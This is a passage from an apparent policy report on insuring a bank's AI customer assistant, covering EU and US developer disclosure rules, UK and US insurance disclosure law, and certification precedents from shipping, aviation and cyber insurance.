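Proeve also says some insurers prefer not to gather better evidence, because an insurer that finds a weakness in a customer's system and does nothing may face a negligence claim. Customers fear that an insurer will use what it finds to dispute a claim. But if insurers base the price on revenue and headcount instead, they charge a bank that caps refunds at $30 the same as a similar bank that allows $3,000, which gives the more careful bank more reason to go without insurance.

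## What information about testing must reach the deployer and its insurer?

An underwriter can ask the bank for any test result and refuse to insure it without an answer. But the bank can pass on only what it has, and much of what it knows about the model comes from the developer. EU and US laws set the minimum that developers must disclose. Insurance law determines what the bank has to tell its insurer, and what happens to a claim if the bank leaves something out or gets it wrong.

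### What developers must disclose in the EU

Suppose the bank operates in the EU. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025). The European Commission's *Article 53* (text as of July 2026) describes two sets of documents that developers must keep up to date. Developers must give the first, a technical file that includes the results of the model's evaluation, to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. The second is for companies that build AI systems on the model, and it must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The developer may still protect its trade secrets.

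The bank should have a right to the documents for builders because it builds the assistant itself and puts it into service. If a vendor built the assistant, the vendor would have that right, and the bank would need a term in its contract to see the documents.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum that builders must receive. The list includes the model's intended tasks, use policies, release date, number of parameters and maximum input length. It also covers information about the data used for testing, but not the test results. A developer could therefore tell the bank where its test questions came from without telling it how many the model got wrong. The bank could argue that nobody understands a model's limitations without knowing its error rate. That is a reasonable reading of Article 53, but it is not settled law.

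Authorities can get much more. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* requires the file on a model with "systemic risk" (in practice, one of the most capable models) to contain evaluation results, the criteria and metrics used and, where applicable, a description of red teaming. Insurers have no right to either set of documents.

Many developers follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to giving builders the relevant information. Builders can ask for more, and signatories normally have 14 days to answer. The bank should use this right to ask for error rates by task. The code's safety and security chapter has developers publish a summary of their risk results, but only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

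Developers of open-source models don't have to produce either set of documents unless the model has systemic risk. A bank that builds on a small open model may have no right to any documentation, although it can download the model and test it.

### What developers must disclose in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to publish a report on each new model's intended uses and restrictions when they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

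AB 2013, another California law in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but not their test results. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, is due to take effect in January 2027.

| Information | EU authorities | Companies building on the model in the EU | Public in the EU | Public under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of tests for the gravest risks | On request | Not on the minimum list | Some summaries, under the voluntary code | Summary, from large developers |
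| Error rates on ordinary tasks | On request, if the developer measured them | Not on the minimum list | No duty | No duty |
| Source of the test data | On request | Yes | No duty | No duty |
| Intended uses and restrictions | On request | Yes | No duty | Yes |

SB 53 requires developers to publish some results that the EU guarantees only to its authorities. But neither law guarantees the bank the figure it most needs from the developer, the error rate on ordinary tasks. The system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic go well beyond these minimums by including tests of hallucination and prompt injection. However, a developer could stop publishing those results next year without breaking either law, which is a risk for any insurer that relies on them.

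### When fine-tuning makes the bank a provider

The AI Act calls the developer a "provider" of the model. A company that modifies the model can become a provider too, and would then have to document what it changed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at a modification that uses one third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes this as an indicative criterion. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

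The bank probably doesn't know how much compute the developer used, and the guidelines set fallback thresholds for that situation. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback is one third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

A common approximation for training compute is six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of one. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters, and the bank trains it three times over on 200,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each:

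6 × 10¹² × (200,000 × 1,000 × 3) = 3.6 × 10²¹ operations

That is about 0.1% of the fallback threshold. The bank would need about 185 million transcripts to reach it. The bank's instructions, product documents and refund tool do not count towards the threshold, because adding them involves no training.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, since even a little fine-tuning on harmless data can greatly weaken its refusals. The Commission still had good reasons to choose compute. A company can calculate it in advance, whereas a threshold based on behaviour would require every small business to run safety tests to find out whether the law applied to it. The Commission also meant to exempt most fine-tuning.

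Because of the exemption, the rules on general-purpose models don't require anyone to record what the bank's fine-tuning did. The developer's duties concern the model it released, and the bank has no duties under these rules. Even a company above the threshold would have to document only its own modification.

### When a new use makes the bank a provider

The AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that evaluate whether a person is creditworthy. Here compute is irrelevant. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company takes on the duties of a high-risk provider in any of three situations:

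- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The bank's assistant is probably not high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a system that scores mortgage applicants as high-risk, but not one that provides customer support. An assistant can even tell applicants how an answer could affect their chance of approval without being high-risk, provided it plays no part in the bank's own credit assessment. Explaining a repayment charge to an existing borrower is even further from credit scoring.

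The bank could become the provider of a high-risk system without any further training, by adding a few sentences to the assistant's instructions. This would happen if it told the assistant to rate each applicant's ability to repay and loan officers used the rating. The bank would then have to meet requirements on accuracy, robustness, human oversight and documentation, and assess the whole system against them. An insurer would find that assessment far more useful than a system card.

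This reading depends on drafts. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a recruitment tool whose vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one, significantly changing the tool's accuracy. Whether that is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the vendor's original assessment anticipated such updates. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly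 to write that assessment. So if the bank bought a credit-scoring tool, its vendor could replace the model and truthfully report no substantial modification, and the underwriter would still need new test results. (Schnurr's paper is for CERRE, a think tank, in a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to.)

The concept doesn't apply to the bank's current assistant because, as Schnurr explains, a general-purpose system has no original assessment to compare a change against.

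Companies with high-risk systems also get better information. Since the EU amended the Act in July 2026, Article 25 has required a system's original provider to tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes and to give it technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many will probably do so, since the Commission's draft would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses.

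Even where that exception applies, a high-risk provider and its model supplier must still agree in writing what information and access the supplier will give (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A bank that used the model to score applicants could therefore insist on a contract that covered test results. If the bank used it only to answer questions and refund fees, it would have to negotiate for those results without that legal requirement to rely on.

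None of this applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date on which the rules start to apply to credit scoring and the other uses on the same list, 16 months later than planned. A one-year policy that began today would expire before then.

### From the bank to its insurer

CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) recommends that information pass between companies that have contracts with each other, with some of it public, some confidential and the most sensitive parts reserved for regulators. The bank's insurer has no contract with the developer, so it would receive confidential results only if the bank were allowed to pass them on. Article 53 protects the confidentiality of documents obtained under it, so the bank probably needs the developer's permission to share them. The bank should ask for that permission when it signs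 the contract, because a developer has little reason to grant it after a dispute has begun.

In the UK, section 3 of the *Insurance Act 2015* requires the bank itself to give the insurer a "fair presentation of the risk" before the contract begins. The bank must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to alert a prudent insurer that it should ask more. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision to accept the risk or set the terms. Statements of fact must be substantially correct, while statements of expectation or belief need only be made in good faith.

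A company knows what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know. It also ought to know whatever a reasonable search would have revealed, including information held by others, such as its agents. What is reasonable depends on the size, nature and complexity of the business (Clyde & Co, 2015). A bank with a department of engineers would have to ask them about their tests, while a shop that rents a chatbot would have to do much less.

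Before the Act took effect, an insurer could void a whole policy over an innocent error, as Sampson, in *The Insurance Act 2015*, describes. The remedy now depends on how serious the breach was and what the insurer would have done if it had known the truth:

- If the breach was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can void the policy, refuse every claim and keep the premium.
- If the breach was neither, but the insurer would have refused the risk, it can void the policy and refuse every claim but must return the premium.
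- If the insurer would have accepted the risk on other terms, such as a lower refund limit, those terms apply as if they had been in the policy from the start.
- If the insurer would have charged more, it can reduce each claim in proportion. It pays the premium it charged divided by the premium it would have charged.

In every case, the insurer has to prove that a fair presentation would have led it to refuse the policy or change its terms.

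### Misrepresentation in the US

US insurance contracts fall under state law, which varies. In general, an insurer can rescind a policy (cancel it from the beginning) if the application contained a material false statement that the insurer relied on. Illinois allows this if the applicant intended to deceive or if the false statement materially affects the risk, so an honest mistake can be enough. Louisiana requires intent to deceive.

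US law usually differs from the UK Act in two ways that matter to the bank. First, an applicant generally has to answer the insurer's questions truthfully but doesn't have to search for information the insurer didn't ask about. California is stricter and allows rescission even for unintentional concealment of a material fact. Second, the insurer usually has to either pay the claim in full or rescind the policy, and can't reduce the payment in proportion to the premium.

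*Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022) shows how an insurer can use an application after a loss. International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, bought a cyber policy from Travelers in April 2022, with a limit of $1 million according to Reed Smith (2022). In the application, its chief executive had signed a form about multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password (JD Supra, 2022, summarising the complaint). After ransomware hit the company in May, Travelers found that ICS had used multi-factor authentication only for its firewall, not for its server or other systems, according to Browne Jacobson.

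Travelers sued on 6 July, arguing that it would not have issued the policy if it had known the truth (Insurance Journal, *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use*, 2022). On 26 August the two sides jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from the start, with no cover for any past or future claim (Insurance Journal, 2022).

Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully* treats the case as a lasting warning to companies that buy cyber insurance. The warning is useful, but the case is a weak precedent because ICS agreed to the judgment. The court therefore never decided whether the statement was false, whether it was material, or how a company should describe a control that covers only some of its systems.

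That last problem often arises in insurance applications that cover AI. If the insurer asks on the form whether the bank tests its assistant for hallucination, the bank could truthfully answer yes after testing the English version but not the Spanish one. The insurer would do better to ask which versions, languages and tools the bank tested, and how many answers it checked.

The UK Act and the US rules were not written with AI tests in mind. The four cases below apply them to the bank.

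### The bank repeats a system card that proves wrong

Suppose the developer reports in its card that the model failed 10 of 10,000 trials of answering from a supplied document. The bank repeats the figure in its application, and the developer later corrects it to 100 failures. Under settled UK law, the bank would be in breach even if it had acted honestly, because a statement of fact has to be substantially correct. Its honesty would only rule out the harshest remedy. The bank might have avoided the breach by writing that the developer *reports* a rate of 0.1%, which would be true even if the figure was wrong. But that is an inference, and a court might decide that the bank had adopted the figure as its own.

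The insurer must also show that the figure affected its terms, which depends on how it set the price. In the earlier pricing example, the underwriter gave the developer's trials a weight of one twentieth and expected an annual loss of $88,000. With the corrected figure, the expected loss would have been $160,000. If premiums are proportional to expected losses, the insurer would pay 55% of each claim, or $550,000 of a $1 million loss. If the underwriter had given the developer's trials no weight, the correction would not have changed the terms and the insurer would have no remedy. An insurer that wants to rely on this rule should keep a record of how it used each result.

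If the developer publishes its correction before the contract begins, the bank should correct its application too, even though the developer's correction is public. Section 5 of the *Insurance Act 2015* presumes that an insurer knows what insurers of that kind of risk would ordinarily be expected to know, but this only excuses a customer from volunteering information and doesn't make a false statement correct.

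In Illinois, the bank could lose the whole policy over the same honest mistake if the figure was material. In Louisiana, the bank would probably keep the policy because it didn't intend to deceive the insurer. Many US application forms ask for answers to the best of the applicant's knowledge, and in cases involving such forms, several courts have considered what the applicant believed.

The bank seems more likely to make a different mistake. It might write that its assistant fails 0.1% of the time, when the card describes the model before the bank fine-tuned it. That statement could be badly wrong even if the card's numbers are all correct.

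### The bank omits a poor result from its own tests

Suppose the bank tests 500 answers and finds 5 failures, then tests another 500 and finds 15, but tells the insurer only about the first test. In the UK this is almost certainly a breach, since the second result would influence a prudent insurer and the bank has it on file. If the person who completed the application had seen both results, the insurer would have a strong case that the omission was deliberate or reckless, and could refuse every claim. If the second result never left the engineering department, the bank would still be in breach, because a reasonable search would have found it, but the graded remedies would apply. The two tests together show a failure rate of 2%, compared with 1% in the first test alone. If the insurer would have doubled the premium at the higher rate, it would pay half of each claim.

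The bank can't solve the problem by sending the insurer everything. Clyde & Co quote the Law Commissions, which proposed the Act, on "data dumping", where a customer buries the important facts in a mass of documents. The Act requires disclosure in a reasonably clear and accessible form. Ten thousand pages of logs with the poor result somewhere among them would probably fail that requirement.

It is less certain whether the bank must disclose a poor result after it has repaired the fault. The bank could argue that the result describes a system that no longer exists. A careful insurer might still want to see it, in case the repair was incomplete. The bank would be safer to report the test results from before and after the repair and explain what it changed.

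In the US, what the bank must disclose about testing depends largely on the insurer's application form. If the form asks for the results of all tests in the past year, leaving one out makes the answer false. If the insurer reused a cyber questionnaire that doesn't mention AI, the bank has said nothing untrue, and in most states the insurer would need to show fraud. An insurer can avoid this by asking for every test since a given date, including those the bank stopped early.

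### The bank never looked

A bank may have test results that nobody in its insurance department asked for, or it may never have tested the assistant. The UK Act clearly covers results that exist, because the bank ought to know whatever a reasonable search would reveal. But the duty is to search available information, and the Act doesn't clearly require anyone to create more, so a bank that has run no tests probably has no results to disclose.

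But the bank does know that it has never tested the assistant, and a prudent insurer would surely want to know that too. The bank should therefore disclose it, although this is an inference from the general rule. If a senior manager suspected that the assistant was giving wrong answers and deliberately avoided finding out, the law would also treat the manager as knowing about them. Clyde & Co call this blind-eye knowledge.

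How far the search extends beyond the bank is less clear. The Act covers information held by other people, and a large bank that had a right to the developer's documents but never requested them would struggle to show that its search was reasonable. The bank could be expected to read the public system card, which would take an afternoon, but not to find results that the developer gives only to the AI Office. Courts have yet to decide whether a reasonable search includes asking the developer for an error rate that it would have sent within 14 days.

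The insurer may already know the card's contents. A specialist in AI risks would reasonably be expected to have read the leading models' cards, so the bank may not have to repeat a poor result from one of them. A general insurer that added AI to a professional policy might not be expected to have read them. This too is inference, and the bank loses nothing by attaching the card.

US law is more lenient toward a bank that never looked at the testing, provided the bank doesn't pretend it did. The insurer usually can't rescind the policy over the bank's ignorance if the application form didn't ask about testing. But a bank that ticks "yes" on a form that does ask, without checking, is in much the same position as ICS.

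### The bank changes the model after the policy begins

Suppose the bank describes its assistant accurately in January and adopts a new model in April. In the UK, the duty of fair presentation applies before the contract is made, so the April change doesn't make the January presentation unfair. Under settled English law, the bank also has no general duty to report an increase in risk during the policy. But the policy itself may require notice, and the cover could cease to apply if the change turned the system into something the policy never described.

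The duty of fair presentation applies again if the bank asks to alter the policy, but section 2 of the *Insurance Act 2015* limits it to changes in risk that are relevant to the alteration. If the bank asks in June to raise its limit from $10 million to $25 million, it will almost certainly have to mention the new model. At renewal the whole duty applies, because renewal creates a new contract. A reasonable search should then include the assistant's version history.

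The result is similar under US law. Rescission depends on whether a statement was false when the bank made it or when the insurer relied on it, and a later change can't make a true statement false. The case is harder if the bank had already decided in January to switch models in April. A UK insurer could then argue that the decision was itself a material circumstance, and a US insurer that had asked about planned changes could argue that the bank's answer was false.

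The bank should also be careful about what it says it will do. ICS's chief executive signed a statement that the company would require multi-factor authentication. If the bank's application says it will test every new version before release, that statement could become a binding promise if the policy makes it a warranty or a condition of cover.

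## How do marine, aviation and cyber insurers rely on other people's certificates?

Insurers have long covered ships and aircraft without inspecting them, because they could rely on someone else's certificate. Cyber insurers had no such certificate at first and have spent the past few years building substitutes. An insurer that wants to copy any of these systems for the bank's assistant needs to know who issues the certificate, who pays for it, how a modification affects it, and what happens to the cover if it lapses.

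### Classification societies

A classification society publishes technical rules for ships and checks each ship against them during construction and in service. Marine insurers invented the system. In 1760 the insurers at Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a committee to assess ships independently. The committee's register graded each hull A, E, I, O or U and the equipment good, middling or bad, according to IACS's *Classification societies* (2022). Lloyd's Register became a separate society in 1834. Today a ship is either in class or not, and the members of IACS, the societies' international association, class more than 90% of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage.

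The shipowner now chooses the society and pays for its surveys, which gives the society a reason to be lenient. The Swedish Club, a mutual insurer owned by shipowners, acknowledges the problem in *Member’s obligations with regard to classification and requirements by Classification Society*. Societies compete for ships, and the strictest may not attract the most. Hull insurers lost heavily in the late 1980s, and critics partly blamed complacent societies, although premiums had also been far too low. IACS now has independent bodies audit its members.

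IACS describes the certificate as a statement that the ship complies with the society's rules, and warns against reading it as a warranty of safety or seaworthiness. An annual survey takes between a few hours and a few days, and the surveyor examines only a sample of the ship. A much more thorough survey takes place every five years. Between surveys, the society depends on the owner to report damage.

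The classification society may suspend a ship's class if the owner makes alterations or repairs that affect class without asking for a surveyor. Class is suspended automatically if the owner misses the annual survey, which must take place within three months before or after the anniversary date.

### When a ship loses its class

Under the Institute Time Clauses Hulls, a standard London form for insuring the ship itself, cover ends automatically on "change, suspension, discontinuance, withdrawal or expiry of her Class". Even a move from one reputable classification society to another ends cover, unless the underwriters agree otherwise in writing. Cefor's *Clause 4*, a commentary from the Nordic association of marine insurers, describes two exceptions. A ship at sea stays insured until it reaches its next port. If the ship lost its class because of damage that the policy covers, cover ends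 only if the ship then sails from that port without the society's approval.

The Nordic insurers' standard terms are more lenient about a change of classification society. Loss of class still ends the cover, but a change of society counts as an alteration of the risk, and the insurer can cancel with 14 days' notice. Cefor explains that if the insurer wants to reject a claim because of the change, it must prove that it would not have accepted the risk had it known. If it would have accepted the risk on other terms, those terms apply.

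In practice, the parties can negotiate. A judgment published by the National Archives describes a case from 2000 in which a ship's class with the Norwegian society DNV expired on 31 August and another society classed it six days later. The lead insurer agreed to keep insuring the ship but cut its insured value from $2.5 million to $1.5 million.

A cargo owner's position is closer to the bank's, because the owner usually depends on someone else's ship, as the bank depends on the developer's model. Under the International Underwriting Association's *Institute Classification Clause* (2001), the agreed insurance cover and rates apply only to cargo on ships classed by an acceptable society, such as an IACS member. The cargo owner only has to check which society classed the ship and doesn't have to understand the survey.

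Somebody still has to check that the certificate exists. In French (2024), a judge in Dubai applied English law to the case of the *Beta*, a tanker worth about $70 million. In 2018 the owners named Bureau Veritas as the ship's classification society and told their insurer that they were renewing its class. The insurer took their word for it, as it usually did. The ship disappeared from its anchorage in 2019 and ended up in the Iranian navy. When the insurer eventually asked Bureau Veritas, it replied that it had never classed the ship.

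French allowed the insurer to void both of its policies on the *Beta*. The owners took no part in the trial, so nobody challenged the insurer's evidence. The case still took nearly three years in court, and the insurer could have avoided the dispute by emailing Bureau Veritas in 2018.

### Type certificates for aircraft

In aviation, a government regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the US, issues a type certificate to approve the design of an aircraft. Each aircraft built to that design also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which stays valid only while the owner maintains and alters the aircraft according to the rules. The manufacturer pays for the tests behind the type certificate, and in the US some of its employees carry out checks on the FAA's behalf.

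A company that wants to make a major change to an approved aircraft design, such as fitting a different engine, generally needs a supplemental type certificate. The regulator examines the change and its effects on the rest of the aircraft, so the company doesn't have to prove the whole design safe again. If the change is so extensive that the regulator would have to re-examine nearly everything, the company needs a new type certificate. The holder of a supplemental certificate can license the modification for use on other aircraft of the same type.

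The weak point of this system is deciding how much of the old approval still applies. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 by amending a certificate first issued in 1967. During development, Boeing gave a piece of flight-control software much more power over the tail than it had assumed in the original safety assessment. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. An underwriter who accepts a developer's old results for an adapted model takes a similar risk, though usually with much less at stake.

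US aviation policies commonly exclude coverage for an aircraft whose airworthiness certificate is not in force. Courts disagree about whether the exclusion applies when the lapse did not contribute to the accident. In *Puckett v. U.S. Fire Insurance* (1984), the certificate had lapsed because the owner missed an inspection, but pilot error caused the crash. The Texas Supreme Court made the insurer pay. Courts in some other states have enforced such exclusions without any link between the lapse and the crash.

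### Underwriters Laboratories

Insurers have sometimes created the tester themselves. Trout and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity. It tests products against published standards and lets those that pass carry its mark. Property insurers had a strong reason to want strict tests because they paid for fire damage. AIUC, by contrast, leaves other insurers to pay most of the claims.

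Manufacturers now pay for the tests. The mark applies to the product as it left the factory, so if a buyer rewires a heater, the mark is no evidence that the altered heater is safe. A system card has the same limitation. The mark works mainly through electrical codes, inspectors and retailers, and losing it doesn't normally end anyone's insurance.

### From questionnaires to scans

For years, applicants for cyber insurance in effect certified themselves by completing an annual questionnaire. Trout (2026) writes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously for weaknesses. They have also broadly agreed to require certain controls, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which is software that looks for signs of attack on individual computers.

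An outside scan shows what a company exposes to the internet, such as an unpatched server or an open login page. It can easily miss an internal gap like the one in the Travelers case, where the company had protected its firewall but not its server. Insurers' partnerships with cloud companies can reveal some of the internal settings that a scan misses.

The insurer usually pays for the scans and recovers the cost through premiums. The insured company has no certificate to renew after a modification, because the next scan should pick up any change that is visible from outside. A bad result generally leads to a warning, a demand for repairs or worse terms at renewal. Some policies pay less if the company has left a known flaw unpatched for too long.

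An insurer could scan the bank's assistant in a similar way by sending it a few hundred mortgage questions a week through the public chat window. The scan would probably catch an outdated repayment charge within days, but it would not show whether last week's refunds went to the right customers.

### Do required controls reduce losses?

Multi-factor authentication makes a stolen password much less useful, so there are good technical reasons to expect fewer break-ins where insurers require it. The insurance figures are weaker evidence. For example, the 29% gap that Trout and colleagues found between the best quarter of cyber insurers and the market is in loss ratios (claims divided by premiums), which can fall without any reduction in harm. If an insurer collects $100 million and pays $70 million in claims, its loss ratio is 70%. If it then raises its prices by half while its customers and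 claims stay the same, the ratio falls to 47%.

Cyber insurers raised their prices sharply in 2020 and 2021, at about the time they began to insist on better controls, so the market's loss ratio doesn't show how much effect each change had. Narrow cover also keeps claims down. Trout and colleagues report that cyber policies cover only 28% of an insured business's losses in an average breach.

Trout also attributes the market's healthy loss ratios partly to crude measures such as company size and sector, which predict total losses well enough for cyber insurance to be profitable. That is plausible, but if size and sector explain much of the insurers' success, that success isn't strong evidence that controls work. A better study would follow similar companies after one insurer imposed a requirement and its competitors didn't.

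Competition can also stop insurers from requiring controls at all, because an applicant that dislikes one insurer's demands can go to another. Trout and colleagues believe that earlier agreement on minimum controls could have reduced the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021. They want reinsurers and market authorities to push for such minimums in AI insurance, because insurers will find it hard to insist on them alone.

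Drawing on the experience of cyber insurance, the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that encourage companies to reduce safety risks. Trout is more hopeful but accepts one of the most serious criticisms, which is that after some cyber incidents, lawyers provided by the insurer have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This may reduce the insurer's legal costs, but the company learns less about how to prevent the next attack. Lawyers might do the same after a bank's AI assistant had misled thousands of customers.

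### When insurers reduce harm

Insurance can also increase harm, because a company that no longer bears the full cost of its mistakes has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Trout now works for AIUC, which did not fund the research.

In this framework, insurers can reduce harm overall only where companies already take too little care. A company may do so because it couldn't pay for the damage it might cause, because its managers are overconfident, or because competitors would get much of the benefit of its safety research. An insurer can sometimes correct this. For example, an insurer that covers most of a neighbourhood benefits when a homeowner fits a fire-resistant roof that also protects the houses next door.

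Whether insurers do correct it depends on the policyholder, the risk, the type of insurer and the structure of the market. Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the company's customers. For leading AI developers, Trout prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the companies it covers, and thinks governments would have to require the insurance for this to happen.

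Nuclear power is the favourite precedent. Specialised insurers inspect the plants, and in the 1970s they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years. According to Trout, this proved to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000. The comparison shows that insurers can price a rare risk with little data. It is weaker evidence that they made the plants safer, because regulators also tightened their rules after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

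Trout finds much less potential in small risks and in accidents that harm a company's own customers, because those customers can take their business elsewhere. Most of the bank's likely claims fit that description. The conclusion is more credible because it goes against the interests of Trout's employer, which insures such failures. But many customers who pay an unnecessary repayment charge will never notice the mistake, so they won't leave over it. Trout counts such gaps in customers' knowledge among the problems that insurers may help to correct, so regular testing by the bank's insurer could still help.

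### What carries over to AI models

| Insured object | Who certifies | Who pays | After a modification | If the certificate lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | Classification society | Shipowner | A surveyor must attend if the change affects class | Hull cover usually ends, sometimes after the ship reaches port |
| Aircraft | Government regulator | Mainly the manufacturer or the company making the change | A major design change needs separate approval | The policy commonly excludes the aircraft |
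| Electrical product | Underwriters Laboratories or a similar tester | Manufacturer | The mark doesn't vouch for the altered product | Usually no direct effect on cover |
| Computer network | Nobody; the insurer combines questionnaires with scans | Mostly the insurer | The next scan may detect it | No certificate to lapse; a bad scan may worsen the terms |
| General-purpose AI model | Nobody; the developer publishes its own tests | Developer | Nobody has to re-examine the adapted model | No certificate to lapse |

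An annual survey is useful for a ship because steel corrodes slowly, and a surveyor can measure its thickness with ultrasound. The bank's assistant, however, may change several times during one policy, and fine-tuning can affect it differently each time. These varying effects would also make aviation's reusable approvals hard to copy. A regulator can approve a new engine once for many aircraft of the same type, but a test of one bank's fine-tuned model shows little about another's.

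AI insurers also have no equivalent of IACS. A cargo insurer can accept or reject a ship by checking a list of societies because those societies have built their rules and reputations over generations. AIUC-1 is new and has no controls for developers, and the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose are still rare. If insurers made an AI certificate as decisive as a ship's class today, they would be relying on a tester whose record nobody can yet judge.

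Some of the older practices would be easier to adopt. A classification society can record the type of service it considered when it classed a ship, and an AI certificate could likewise name the model version, tools and use that the tester examined. Marine insurers can also learn about changes to a ship's class without relying on the owner. IACS says that when a society suspends or withdraws a ship's class, it announces this on its website and informs underwriters who ask. Members of The Swedish Club must also authorise their classification society to release its records to the club. The bank's insurer has no comparable access to the developer's records.

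Aviation's separation of the design from the individual aircraft may be the most useful precedent. The system card could serve as evidence about the developer's model. The bank could keep a second file on its own assistant, with a dated entry for each adaptation and the tests that followed. When the bank added its refund tool, the underwriter would look for new refund tests in the bank's file, without asking the developer to repeat its work.

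## Can cover be made conditional on the developer's safety results?

No public policy wording or US state filing appears to make a deployer's cover depend on the developer's safety results. A private contract could still contain such a term. Leung and colleagues point out that outsiders generally can't read the policies customers sign, and that some forms filed with US states aren't public either.

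An insurer could write a term making cover conditional on the developer's safety results. Whether it worked would depend on whether the bank could comply with it and on what the law lets an insurer do after a breach.

### What insurers tie cover to instead

Insurers that name AI in their policies mostly rely on their own tests or on the customer's records. Munich Re gives the example of a car maker that uses AI for final quality checks and insures against the error rate rising above a threshold. Under the terms in Munich Re's white paper, the insurer can pause cover if the underlying foundation model gets worse, but the decision depends on how the model performs, not on what the developer publishes. AIUC's cover depends on AIUC's own certificate. ElevenLabs obtained its policy after 5,835 tests of its voice agents.

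Armilla and HSB don't mention any condition about developers' evaluations when describing their liability cover, and public accounts of Testudo's policy don't mention one either. HSB's cover is added to other insurers' business policies, according to Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*. The exclusions that ISO and W. R. Berkley filed in US states remove cover regardless of how well the model did in its tests.

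The nearest published terms are for an older Armilla product, a performance warranty for customers of AI vendors, described in One80's *Brokers' Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Armilla tested the vendor's model, wrote a report, and promised each customer up to $1 million if the model fell short of the figures in the report. The warranty did not apply if the vendor changed the model in a way that altered its performance relative to the report. A customer with a claim first had to give the vendor time to fix the fault, then supply the data needed to reproduce the failure and access to the version in use.

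Those terms make payment depend on a test result and a stable model, but Armilla ran the test itself. They also leave a gap for companies like the bank. If the vendor had built its product on another company's model and that company updated the model, the vendor could argue that it had modified nothing.

Insurers sometimes receive developers' results with an application. *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Help Net Security) reports that underwriters now request model cards and evaluation results. However, *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a law firm's presentation to the Lloyd's Market Association, suggests application questions about who checks the output, what training staff receive and how contracts divide the risk, and none about the developer's test results.

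Hopkins also gives a sample exclusion that would remove cover for claims over promises made by a customer-service chatbot, which is almost exactly the bank's mortgage problem. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, report that some insurers offer endorsements that restore AI cover under defined conditions. An insurer that wanted cover to depend on test results could most easily put the requirement in such an endorsement.

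### Seven ways to write the condition

The insurer can choose from at least seven kinds of term. For each, the table shows whether the bank can know that it complies, whether it can control its compliance, and whether the term still describes the assistant after adaptation.

| Device | Can the bank know? | Can the bank control it? | Does it still describe the assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement in the application about the developer's result | It knows what the developer published, but not whether it is right | Only its own wording | No, it describes the released model |
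| Condition precedent that the developer has published a given result | Yes | Only by choosing another model | No |
| Continuing warranty on the model version | Only in part, because some changes leave the version name alone | Only while the developer offers that version | Only if it also lists the bank's own changes |
| Duty to notify changes | Only for changes it learns of | Yes, for those changes | Yes, if new tests follow |
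| Requirement to keep a certificate | Yes | Mostly, though a new model may fail the tests | Yes, if the certificate names the assistant and its version |
| Payout tied to measured performance | Yes, after each measurement | In part | Yes, if someone measures the assistant itself |
| Price adjustment | Yes, if the policy contains the formula | In part | Depends on whose tests the formula uses |

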